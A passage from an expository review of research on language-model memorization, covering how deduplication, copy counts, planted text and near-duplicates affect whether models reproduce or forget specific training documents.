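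They tried the same measure on 20,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The photograph with the smallest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another photograph's influence on it was 0.6681. The two were near-duplicates that nobody had planted. The researchers considered only photographs with self-influence above the median. That restriction makes sense because two influences close to zero can have a ratio near 1 by chance. The margin takes no less computation than self-influence, since it also requires the influence of every other training example.

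### Removing every exact copy

If near-duplicates can stand in for a missing document, then removing all the exact copies of a passage may not stop a model from producing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They first trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly, which yielded 151,598 passages of 50 tokens. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

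The new model still completed 40% of the passages word for word. When the researchers repeated the experiment with models of three other sizes, from about 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters, the share was between 40% and 48%.

They also tried stricter filters, which delete any 50-token stretch of text that shares a shorter run of *n* consecutive tokens (an n-gram) with one of the passages. The table gives the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters.

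| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training text kept (approx.) | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

Extending the filter from exact copies to shared runs of ten tokens prevents most of the remaining completions and removes less than 2% of the corpus. The strictest filter lowers the completion rate by only another 1.5 percentage points but removes nearly a third of the training text, because many harmless sentences share five tokens with one of the 151,598 passages.

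Near-duplicates explain many of the remaining completions. The researchers picked a few of these passages at random, because checking all of them would have taken too much compute, and searched the corpus for similar text. They found near-duplicates every time. One passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution. The exact filter missed other pages that left out a few words of the quotation or split "wherein" into two words. Templates also produce near-duplicates. A genealogy site, for example, has a page for each surname, and little but the name differs between pages.

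Some passages needed no source document because the prompt already contained the answer. Many came from pages of presentation slides that print the title twice, so the model only had to repeat text from the prompt. Others continued a regular pattern, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a series of dates. These passages made up a growing share of the completions as the filter became stricter. Liu and colleagues confirmed the shift in three ways. In one, they tested a model trained on entirely different web pages, and it completed a larger share of the passages that had survived the stricter filters.

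One passage that survived the five-token filter lists the first American presidents with their terms of office. A model would need to know some history to continue this list. The model most likely learned the names and dates from other documents and put them in the expected order. If so, it reproduced the passage because it knew the facts, much as a retrained model would still name the capital of France.

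The 40% figure covers only passages that a model had already recited, including a great deal of boilerplate, so it does not apply to deleted documents in general. Liu and colleagues also deleted only the matching stretches of text and left the rest of each page in the corpus. If a phone number appears on only one page, deleting that page leaves no near-duplicate for a model to learn it from. The exact filter does not account for all of the other 60% either. A second model trained on the full corpus would probably have failed on some of those passages too, because the first model must have only narrowly succeeded on some of them.

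Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-copy experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 210 billion tokens after replacing the training sequences that contained any of 1,000 memorized passages. The model still completed 74.4% of the passages, according to the main text, though an appendix gives the figure only as above 60%. The result may be higher than Liu and colleagues' because many of the passages were software licences and other boilerplate, and because fewer passages were removed. Liu and colleagues deleted more than 150,000 passages at once, so they must often have deleted several variants of the same text together.

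Bordt and Pawelczyk also compared their model with the original OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on the passages. Even the original completed fewer of them at other points in its training than at the point the researchers had used to select them. So a model can fail to complete some of the passages by chance, even when none were deleted from its training data.

Both groups retrained from scratch, so for exact copies their models met the standard for document-level removal, but the models still produced many of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a particular text. A company that has promised to prevent a certain output would also have to remove the near-duplicates or filter the model's output.

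### An estimate without retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, try to avoid the cost of retraining by using only the finished model. They divide a training passage into a beginning, $p$, and a continuation, $s$. A model may give $s$ a high probability after $p$ because it memorized the passage, or because $s$ is common everywhere. Their example is "The murder was committed by", followed by "John Doe", a standard placeholder name. To tell the two cases apart, they calculate the ratio

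$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

The method takes the probability of a passage's continuation after the passage's own beginning and divides it by the continuation's average probability after many other passages drawn at random from the training data. It counts the passage as memorized if the first probability exceeds one threshold, so that the model could realistically produce the text, and the ratio exceeds another.

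To check the method, Tiwari and colleagues trained small models with 124 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They chose 50 passages that end in a name, from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. For each passage, they trained a separate model without it. The correlation between their ratio and counterfactual memorization, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.71, which accounts for about half of the variation. They got a similar result with planted near-duplicates. They recommend the ratio for ranking passages, but not as a replacement for the counterfactual score.

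They then applied the method to two families of released models, Llama and OPT, with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the passages that would count as memorized based on probability alone failed the new test. The share was highest when the continuation was a short name, often of a country or politician. It was around 40% for passages that each occur only once in OPT's training data. So even when a passage has only one exact source, the model might produce its continuation without having trained on that source.

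These percentages depend on the threshold for the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues set it separately for each model, using the average ratio of texts that are easy to predict, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a fixed rate of false alarms. The method also requires samples from the original training data, and they have not adapted it to models fine-tuned on instructions or human ratings.

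A continuation can also be rare in general but supported by many documents. "Paris" is unlikely after a random passage but almost certain after "The capital of France is". The ratio of these probabilities is therefore large, and the method could count the sentence as memorized although thousands of documents support it. The second half of a software licence raises the same problem because it rarely follows anything except the first half. Counterfactual memorization would give one copy of either text a score near zero. The ratio cannot establish that a model depends on one particular document, though it can identify continuations that are common everywhere.

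### The distance to current models

The largest model these groups trained from scratch had 2.8 billion parameters, and the most text they used for training was 210 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has about 145 times as many parameters, and Meta trained it on about 70 times as much text. None of these groups measured the self-influence of single documents in a model near that size.

The main reason is the amount of computation required. One of the 1.6-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues trained took eight days on a single high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 900,000 processor-days. Four hundred such models, each trained on a quarter of the data, would take about 90 million processor-days.

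It is hard to predict how the scores would change with size, because several things change together. Larger models memorize more. Liu and colleagues could extract 76,648 passages from their smallest model and 175,813 from their largest, trained on the same corpus. But a bigger corpus is more likely to contain another version of any given text, which reduces the effect of removing one version. Large models also train on most documents only a few times and can forget them over the rest of a long training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted batches of about two million tokens that the original OLMo-2-1B had never seen. Just after training on each batch, their model predicted it much better than the original did, but this advantage gradually disappeared. Because that result is an average over a whole batch, the model could still have retained a few memorized strings.

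The lack of tests on facts is a bigger gap than size. These experiments measured how well models predict or reproduce text, and none of them removed one page about a well-known fact and then asked the model about it. Zhang and colleagues mention "Paris is a city in France" only as an example of the general knowledge that their measure should exclude. Kandpal and colleagues did retrain a model without the documents that bear on certain facts, but they removed all of those documents together. The claim that deleting a single page about Paris leaves the model's answer unchanged is therefore an inference from the theory and from the near-zero influence of most documents on other texts. The inference is strong, but it is weaker for a fact that only five or ten pages state.

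A developer could fill part of this gap without extra training runs. Before training a large model, it could choose several thousand documents of one kind, such as local news reports, and leave out a random half. After training, it could compare how well the model predicts the included and omitted documents, and ask it questions about the facts in both halves. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that ten experiments could share one training run with little effect on the model or on each other. Such an experiment would measure the average effect of including a local news report, but not the effect of any particular report.

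## Counting copies and extracting text from released models

Testing a finished model requires no retraining and works for models of any size. Researchers who have the training corpus can also count the copies of each passage and check whether the model outputs a passage more often when the corpus contains more copies of it.

### How to measure extraction

An extraction test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether its output matches the suffix. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) require an exact match under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

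Greedy decoding gives a single yes-or-no answer. Systems in ordinary use often sample tokens instead, so a suffix that fails the greedy test may still come out regularly. Newer studies therefore calculate the probability of the whole suffix:

$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the prefix and $s$ is the suffix, which is $\ell$ tokens long. The formula multiplies the probabilities of each suffix token given the true text before it. This requires running the model on the passage once, rather than generating thousands of samples.

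*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model, gave the exact continuation of one passage a probability of 0.1431. The greedy test misses it because a slightly different continuation had a probability of 0.1477. Someone who kept entering the same prefix would still get Fitzgerald's exact words about once in seven tries. The chance of getting them at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-0.1431)^n$, which reaches 95% at 20 tries.

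Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001. The table shows what this threshold and two other probabilities mean for a 50-token suffix.

| Probability of the suffix | Average probability per token (geometric mean) | Average number of tries until it appears | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1431 | 96% | 7 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 87% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
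| 10⁻²¹ | 38% | 10²¹ | about 3 × 10²¹ |

Requiring an exact match also excludes near-copies. In the *Gatsby* example, three continuations that differ by a few tokens have a combined probability of 0.36. When Cooper and colleagues allowed small differences in their tests of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

### Strings from a single document

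Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that outsiders could recover training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 600,000 samples with no prompt or a very short one, then looked for text to which GPT-2 assigned a surprisingly high probability, for example relative to a smaller model's probability or to how well a file-compression program could shrink the text. They inspected 1,800 candidates and, with help from GPT-2's developers, confirmed that 604 contained memorized text. Most of it was news, error logs, licences and similar material, but 16 samples contained the contact details of private individuals.

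Some of the strings came from only one training document, but a single document can contain the same string many times. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings that each occurred in just one document, between 10 and 311 times. GPT-2 also went through its training data about 12 times, so even the string with ten copies came up about 120 times during training.

The researchers studied the effect of repetition within one document, a page on the text-sharing site Pastebin that listed many Reddit links, some of them repeatedly. They prompted GPT-2 with the opening text the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations. The model produced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times on the page and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version of GPT-2 produced none of the tested links.

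A deletion request is easier to fulfill if all the copies are in one document, because removing that document removes them all. In the earlier toy calculation, each copy was in a separate document, so deleting one would leave the others. The number of copies therefore indicates how much the model trained on the text, but somebody deleting it needs to know how many documents contain it. Taking a page off the web is not enough either, since GPT-2 produced some text that had already disappeared from the pages it came from.

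### What deduplication changes

Developers often deduplicate a corpus, which means removing repeated text before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applies two deduplication methods to C4. One finds strings of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document and deletes the extra copies. The other removes whole documents that nearly match another. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but about 7% of its tokens still belonged to a repeated 50-token string. One 61-word sentence recommending design ideas for weddings occurred 61,036 times.

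The researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original corpus and one on each of its two deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the first model's output tokens were part of a 50-token string copied from the training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. After a second pass, the gap was smaller, at 1.6% compared with 0.26% and 0.17%. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

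Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in counterfactual memorization when they compared C4 with a version without near-duplicates. The two results are compatible. Most documents in C4 have no near-duplicates, so removing near-duplicates of other documents has little effect on their scores. Removing near-duplicates greatly reduces recitation because much of the text that models recite is repeated in the training data.

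In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel measured how often models recite a string depending on how many copies of it are in the training data. They counted identical strings of 100 characters anywhere in the corpus, so two copies could be in the same document or in different ones. They generated text without prompts from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the models produced a string with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. If the models produced strings in proportion to how often they occurred in training, the ratio would be ten. Kandpal and colleagues leave the reason for this steep rise to future research.

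They also tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. In a million samples, the model trained on the original C4 produced about 1.4 million different 400-character strings from its training data, and the model trained on the deduplicated version produced about 68,000. This is about a twentyfold reduction, while Lee and colleagues had found a roughly tenfold reduction using a different measure. The second result is not an independent replication because both groups tested the same models.

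### Copies, model size and prompt length

In a 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues prompted four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, using passages from the Pile, their public training corpus. They counted every occurrence of a passage in the corpus, whether in one document or several, and selected about 1,000 passages for each combination of length and frequency. Each passage ended with a 50-token suffix, about 25 words.

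The share of passages that the models completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, between 2 and 900 copies. It also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. So a passage that seems to be missing from a model may only need a longer prompt, which makes it hard to verify a deletion by prompting the model to recite the passage.

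The sample deliberately included far more repeated text than a random one would, so these percentages do not describe the whole corpus. The researchers concluded from a random sample that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

A comparison with GPT-2 tested whether the models were simply good at guessing. The largest GPT-2 model, which had trained on a different collection of web pages, completed about 6% of the same passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

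### Comparing training text with unseen text

A more direct check is to give one model both text from its training data and similar text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B and Wikipedia in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage exactly.

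| Length of the suffix | Training passages completed | Rate for unseen passages | Unseen rate as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

Prediction alone thus accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction of 10-token suffixes. The figure for 50 tokens is probably too high, because it comes from a single "unseen" passage that turned out to be in the training data.

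Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a test with a fixed false-positive rate. They rank unseen suffixes by the probability the model assigns to them. With 5,000 unseen passages and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest probability, and a training passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher. They then subtract the false-positive rate from the share of training passages that pass. At a rate of about 0.1%, they estimate that 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes are memorized but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones, which reverses the impression that the table gives. A short suffix needs a probability close to 1 to pass because the model also gives some unseen short suffixes a high probability, whereas few unseen 50-token suffixes have more than a minute probability.

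The same comparison exposes prompts that themselves supply the target text. Some researchers use a search program to find a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treat success as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used such a program to make Llama 2 13B produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The search had put the necessary information into the prompt.

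Guessing affects some of the older counts more than others. Most of the studies above used strings of about 50 tokens or more, for which guessing matters little, and the 2022 study included a comparison with GPT-2. Guessing also cannot explain the effect of deduplication, since it would raise the figures for both models. Claims based on short matches without any comparison are much weaker. Subtracting 24% would not reliably correct them, though, because that figure comes from one model and one kind of text, and it does not show which matches were guesses.

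Length also matters less when the text is hard to guess. A ten-digit phone number is short, but a model that was not trained on it has practically no chance of producing it. The right comparison would be with phone numbers in the same format that were not in the training data, and even one correct number would then be strong evidence of memorization. The random strings from GPT-2 remain convincing for the same reason, though some are only 10 or 17 characters long.

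Cooper and colleagues also reject the conclusion, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues among others, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization because models can complete passages whose exact copies were removed from the training data. They object that near-duplicates remained, so the models had in effect seen the text. Their point is fair if the question is whether a model memorized some version of a passage. But near-duplicates are still a problem for someone who wants one document deleted, as Liu and colleagues pointed out, because the model may complete its text even after the document is removed.

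### Whole books

Researchers have used these methods to measure how much of a book a model has memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite a study by Cooper, Lemley and others that extracted parts of copyrighted books word for word from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also cite a January 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues that obtained nearly exact text from production models, which companies offer to customers. Lemley and Cooper distinguish memorization, a property of the model's parameters, from extraction, which users can observe in its output. The distinction matters in copyright law, where a German court and a British court have disagreed about whether a model itself can be a copy of its training works.

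Outsiders usually can't count the copies of a text in a production model's training data because they don't have that data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) covers nine models whose training data is unavailable to outsiders, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Extraction can still show that such a model has memorized a text, but not how often the text occurred in training.

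In the 2026 study of matched text, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data. They paired each with a newer book by the same author, published after the training data ended. From the newer books they removed quotations of older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the newer *Hunger Games* novel, because the model could have memorized those. They then calculated the probability of every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it, and used the highest probability in each newer book as the threshold for the older one.

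By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*. But the probability thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries to obtain with 95% confidence, which at a thousand tries per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 tries, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model would produce exactly falls to 12.3%, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and can be obtained in a realistic number of tries.

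The higher percentages call for more caution than the lower ones. Each threshold depends on a single newer book, and there is no false-positive rate, unlike for Wikipedia. A famous novel also has reviews, summaries and fan sites, which could make its names and plot easier to predict than those of a book the model has never seen. This concern matters little for passages that the model reproduces word for word within a few thousand tries.

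### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

A software licence, an alphabetical list and a stranger's email address may all pass the same extraction test for different reasons. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorized text into three categories, based on how people talk about human memory. Models recite text that appeared many times in training, reconstruct text that follows a predictable template, and recollect text that appeared only rarely.

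Deleting a document probably leaves other copies of a recited text in the training data, and the model may not need any copy to produce a reconstructed one. A recollected passage is the most likely to be lost when its document is deleted, as long as nothing besides its few copies supports it.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues used the categories in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) to study why some text has to be repeated before a model memorizes it and some does not. They studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published saved versions from throughout training. They classified memorized passages with more than five copies as recited and those with five or fewer as recollected, and left out text with internal repetition. They also selected two comparison groups that the model had not memorized, one of repeated passages and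 one of rare passages. Each of the four groups contained 32 passages.

At each saved version of the model, Eichin and colleagues simulated a training step that included the passage. They measured how closely the resulting parameter change matched the direction that would make the passage more probable, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the model with one billion parameters, the average match was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for those never memorized. The rest of the training data tended to push the parameters against the recited passages but had little effect on the recollected ones. They conclude that recited text needs repetition because other training keeps overwriting it.

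This is plausible, but the simulated steps are not the ones that trained the model, and the groups are small. Other training also had little effect on the passages that the model never memorized, including the repeated ones. So a lack of interference cannot explain why the model memorizes a rare passage, and repetition alone does not cause interference. Eichin and colleagues also found that 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized failed the same exact-match test. They suspect that small numerical differences between computers are the cause, which suggests that a pass-or-fail test is unreliable for passages near the borderline.

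### Why more copies can mean less influence for each

In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, near-duplicates could make a text easier to extract while lowering its self-influence, because extraction depends on all the copies together and self-influence measures the effect of only one.

If ten copies make a string 1,000 times as frequent in the output as one copy, as Kandpal and colleagues found, the frequency grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies. Suppose the same curve described the effect of deleting copies of one particular string. Deleting one of two copies would then reduce the string's frequency in the output by 88%, one of ten by 27%, and one of a hundred by 3%. With nine of the ten copies left, the model would still produce the string 729 times as often as with only one.

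The share that each copy contributes therefore falls as copies accumulate, but the absolute amount each new copy adds rises at first. On this curve, the tenth copy adds far more output than the second. This rise must eventually end because no probability can exceed 1, and once a model almost always completes a passage, another copy adds almost nothing. The toy calculation in which the model needed three copies had the same shape.

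### Why the counts do not establish a cause

The illustration assumed that a curve drawn through different strings also describes what would happen to a single string if it had more or fewer copies. Observations of released models cannot confirm this. Texts with a thousand copies are often licences, advertisements and templates, while texts with one copy range from diary entries to corrupted tables. The repeated texts may be easier to learn for other reasons, such as simple wording. They are also likely to have more near-duplicates, which a count of exact copies leaves out. These differences could account for some of the rise in extraction that researchers attribute to copies.

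Deduplication studies are stronger evidence because Lee and colleagues trained models on both the original and the deduplicated corpus. These studies establish that repetition causes much of the recitation. But the researchers removed millions of repeated strings at once, so the result does not measure how much any one copy contributed.

Extraction also doesn't show which training document a model learned a text from. If Llama 3.1 70B completes a famous sentence from *The Da Vinci Code*, it may have learned the sentence from the novel, from reviews that quote it, or from both. A publisher could use the result as evidence that the model memorized the sentence, but a model trained without the publisher's file might still produce it. To isolate the effect of the number of copies, researchers have to add text that exists nowhere else to the training data and choose how many copies to include.

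## Training runs with planted text

In a released model's training data, the texts with the most copies may also be the easiest to learn. Researchers who train their own model can separate the effects of repetition and difficulty by adding texts that the corpus does not contain and randomly choosing how many copies of each to include. Easy and difficult texts are then equally likely to get one copy or a hundred, so if the model memorizes the texts with a hundred copies better on average, the extra copies caused the difference.

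Texts with no planted copies serve as the comparison group. The average difference in model performance between texts planted once and texts never planted estimates the average counterfactual memorization for texts of that kind, but not for any particular text.

### Hubble's paired models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight main models in four pairs. In each pair, the "standard" model trained on English web pages, and the "perturbed" model trained on nearly the same pages plus the planted text. The four pairs cover every combination of model size (one billion or eight billion parameters) and amount of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens).

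The planted texts include passages from Project Gutenberg books, Wikipedia articles about events more recent than the web pages, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, chat logs, and test questions from standard benchmarks. They also include invented biographies. One describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 1968, and gives her college, her email address and a long random identifier.

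The researchers randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, though they left out 4 and 64 for some of the smaller collections. Before adding the copies, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched a planted text, so that no text would appear more often than intended. They then inserted each copy between two ordinary documents, as if it were a separate web page. The copies make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

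With so many experiments in one training run, some planted texts could have affected how well the model memorized others. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three more one-billion-parameter models, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the privacy texts and one with only the benchmark questions. Each model gave about the same results on its own texts as the model trained on all the planted texts.

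### Copies, corpus size and timing

Wei and colleagues measured how well membership inference attacks on the largest perturbed model could distinguish planted texts from texts left out of training. The simplest attack classifies a text as training data if the model predicts it well. They report its success as an AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen planted text above a randomly chosen omitted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

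| Copies among 500 billion tokens | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one copy, the attack does little better than guessing, and the best of the four attacks the researchers tried reached no more than 0.58. So on average, one planted document has only a small effect on a model of this size, even on how well it predicts that document's text. With 64 copies, the attack is almost perfect, so removing one copy would probably make no visible difference.

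One copy can still affect a model trained on a smaller corpus. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, including a single copy of each test question in the training data raised accuracy on three benchmarks, one of which tests knowledge of simple facts.

The number of copies a model needs also depends on the test. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted the passage significantly better, but it did not recite passages more often until there were 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, it gave a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the others, but it was much less accurate if the prompt contained only the person's name. It also memorized some kinds of detail, such as email addresses, differently from others, so a model may retain one fact from a document and lose another.

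In nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the same planted texts were among 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a protection for sensitive data. But the eight-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the one-billion-parameter model did. Developers usually increase both model and corpus size, so the Hubble results do not show how strongly a much larger model would memorize a single page.

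To study timing, the researchers trained six one-billion-parameter models with the planted texts appearing only in one half or quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. Versions saved during training showed that a model could learn the texts and then forget them once the copies stopped. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. A page that appeared early in training may therefore have left little of its wording in the model to delete, while the same page may still be extractable if it appeared near the end.

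Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive data early in training for this reason. This only helps with data the developer has already recognized as sensitive, and the developer could often leave that data out altogether.

They also tried three unlearning methods, RMU, RR and SatImp, on half of the texts with 256 copies, and checked whether the other half stayed memorized. All three also damaged memorization of the texts that were meant to be kept, so none achieved the intended result, although SatImp came closest.

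### Copies with a few words changed

The main Hubble models were trained on exact copies, but copies on the web often differ by a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much such copies reinforce one another. They studied copyright traps, which are unique passages that an author hides in a web page to check later whether a company has trained a model on it. A trap needs many copies to leave a detectable trace, but developers who deduplicate their data would remove exact copies, so the researchers tried "fuzzy duplicates", in which a few tokens differ from copy to copy.

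The researchers started with a 100-token passage that a language model had generated, so it was unlikely to exist anywhere else. To make a fuzzy duplicate, they picked some of its tokens at random. A second model, which specializes in filling blanks, suggested 50 likely replacements for each token, and they chose one at random. They made nine altered versions this way, with changes in different places, and inserted these and the original at random points in a public-domain book.

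The researchers did this for 100 passages in 100 books and trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model for one pass over the books. They then ran a membership test on the 100 original passages and 100 similar ones that were not in the books. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and a single exact copy gave 0.59. The table shows the results for fuzzy duplicates, with the changes either at random positions or spread evenly through the passage. The "longest match" is the longest run of identical tokens that any two of the ten versions share, averaged over the passages.

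| Tokens changed per altered copy | AUC, random positions | Longest match, random positions | AUC, evenly spread | Longest match, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 tokens | 0.86 | 41 tokens |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 tokens | 0.83 | 22 tokens |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 tokens | 0.75 | 11 tokens |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 tokens | 0.65 | 6 tokens |

Copies with four tokens changed are almost as effective as exact copies at making the model memorize the original. Copies with about a third of their tokens changed still make the model memorize the original better than it would from the original alone. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory because the model combines overlapping pieces of several texts.

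An AUC does not translate directly into a number of copies, but a later paper by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), *The mosaic memory of large language models*, introduced a measure that does. They recorded the AUC for each number of exact copies from one to ten, worked out how many exact copies would give the same AUC as a set of fuzzy duplicates, and divided that by the number of fuzzy duplicates. A fuzzy duplicate scores 1 if it counts as much as an exact copy and 0 if it adds nothing.

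In four models from different developers, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens changed scored between 0.60 and 0.65, so two such copies add more than one exact copy does. With 50 tokens changed, the score was between 0.13 and 0.19. Inserting extra tokens lowered the score only slightly. In one of the models, a copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens still scored 0.83. Changing the order had a larger effect, and reversing the relative order of only 10% of a copy's token pairs lowered its score to about 0.53.

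### Wording and meaning

These results leave open whether the model memorizes the words or their meaning, since a passage with four plausible substitutions usually keeps much the same meaning. Shilov and colleagues tested this by comparing plausible replacements with random ones in GPT-Neo, the 1.3-billion-parameter model they used for most of their tests. Copies with 10 tokens changed scored 0.65 when the replacements were plausible and 0.54 when they were random. Copies with 15 plausible replacements scored 0.52. Preserving the meaning therefore helped, but less than the number of matching tokens did.

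They also asked three language models to paraphrase the passages. The three sets of paraphrases scored 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34, so matching one exact copy would take between three and eight paraphrases. A copy with 15 random replacements, which would often make little sense, scored 0.43. The highest-scoring paraphrases also kept the most of the original wording. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mainly memorized wording. In 2024 they had given meaning more weight because plausible replacements worked better than random ones, but their later comparison indicates the advantage is small.

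The membership test is somewhat biased towards this conclusion because it measures how well a model predicts the exact tokens of the original passage. A model could learn every fact in a passage from paraphrases and still do badly on the test. Shilov and colleagues also only briefly trained existing models further, on fewer than nine million tokens, and they say that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

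Wei and colleagues tested facts more directly by training additional Hubble models on paraphrases of the invented biographies instead of exact copies. These models could answer reworded questions about personal details. When the prompt contained only a person's name, the larger model was more accurate after training on many paraphrases than after training on the same number of exact copies. The paraphrases seem to have taught the model the facts in a more usable form, although Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases contribute little to memorizing a text.

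Benchmark questions gave the opposite result from biographies, as a model trained on paraphrases of exam questions failed to answer the originals. In another test, Wei and colleagues planted multiple-choice word puzzles in the training data, then presented them as sentences with a blank to fill. On some of these sentences, the model became less accurate as the number of planted copies increased. The difference may be that a biography states simple facts outright, whereas the answer to a puzzle applies only to one question. A developer who wants a model to forget a passage has to look for slightly altered copies, but that search will not find every document that taught the model the facts in the passage.

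### Why deduplication leaves altered copies in place

The usual 50-token filter can miss two versions of a 100-token passage that differ by one token in each quarter, because they can share at most 48 consecutive tokens. In the 2024 experiment, ten versions with evenly spread changes of this kind still produced an AUC of 0.86. Filters that compare whole documents can miss a passage that appears in two otherwise different documents.

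Shilov and colleagues looked for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, a training corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its creators had already removed near-identical documents, about half of the source data. The researchers chose 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the corpus for similar text, and extrapolated to the rest. They estimated that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 more versions within 14 edits. In their experiments, a copy this similar had added at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so the altered versions of such a passage probably contribute more to its memorization than the exact copies do.

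A 50-token filter would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each passage. Many come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. But the researchers chose frequently repeated passages and did not expect a typical passage to have many fuzzy duplicates.

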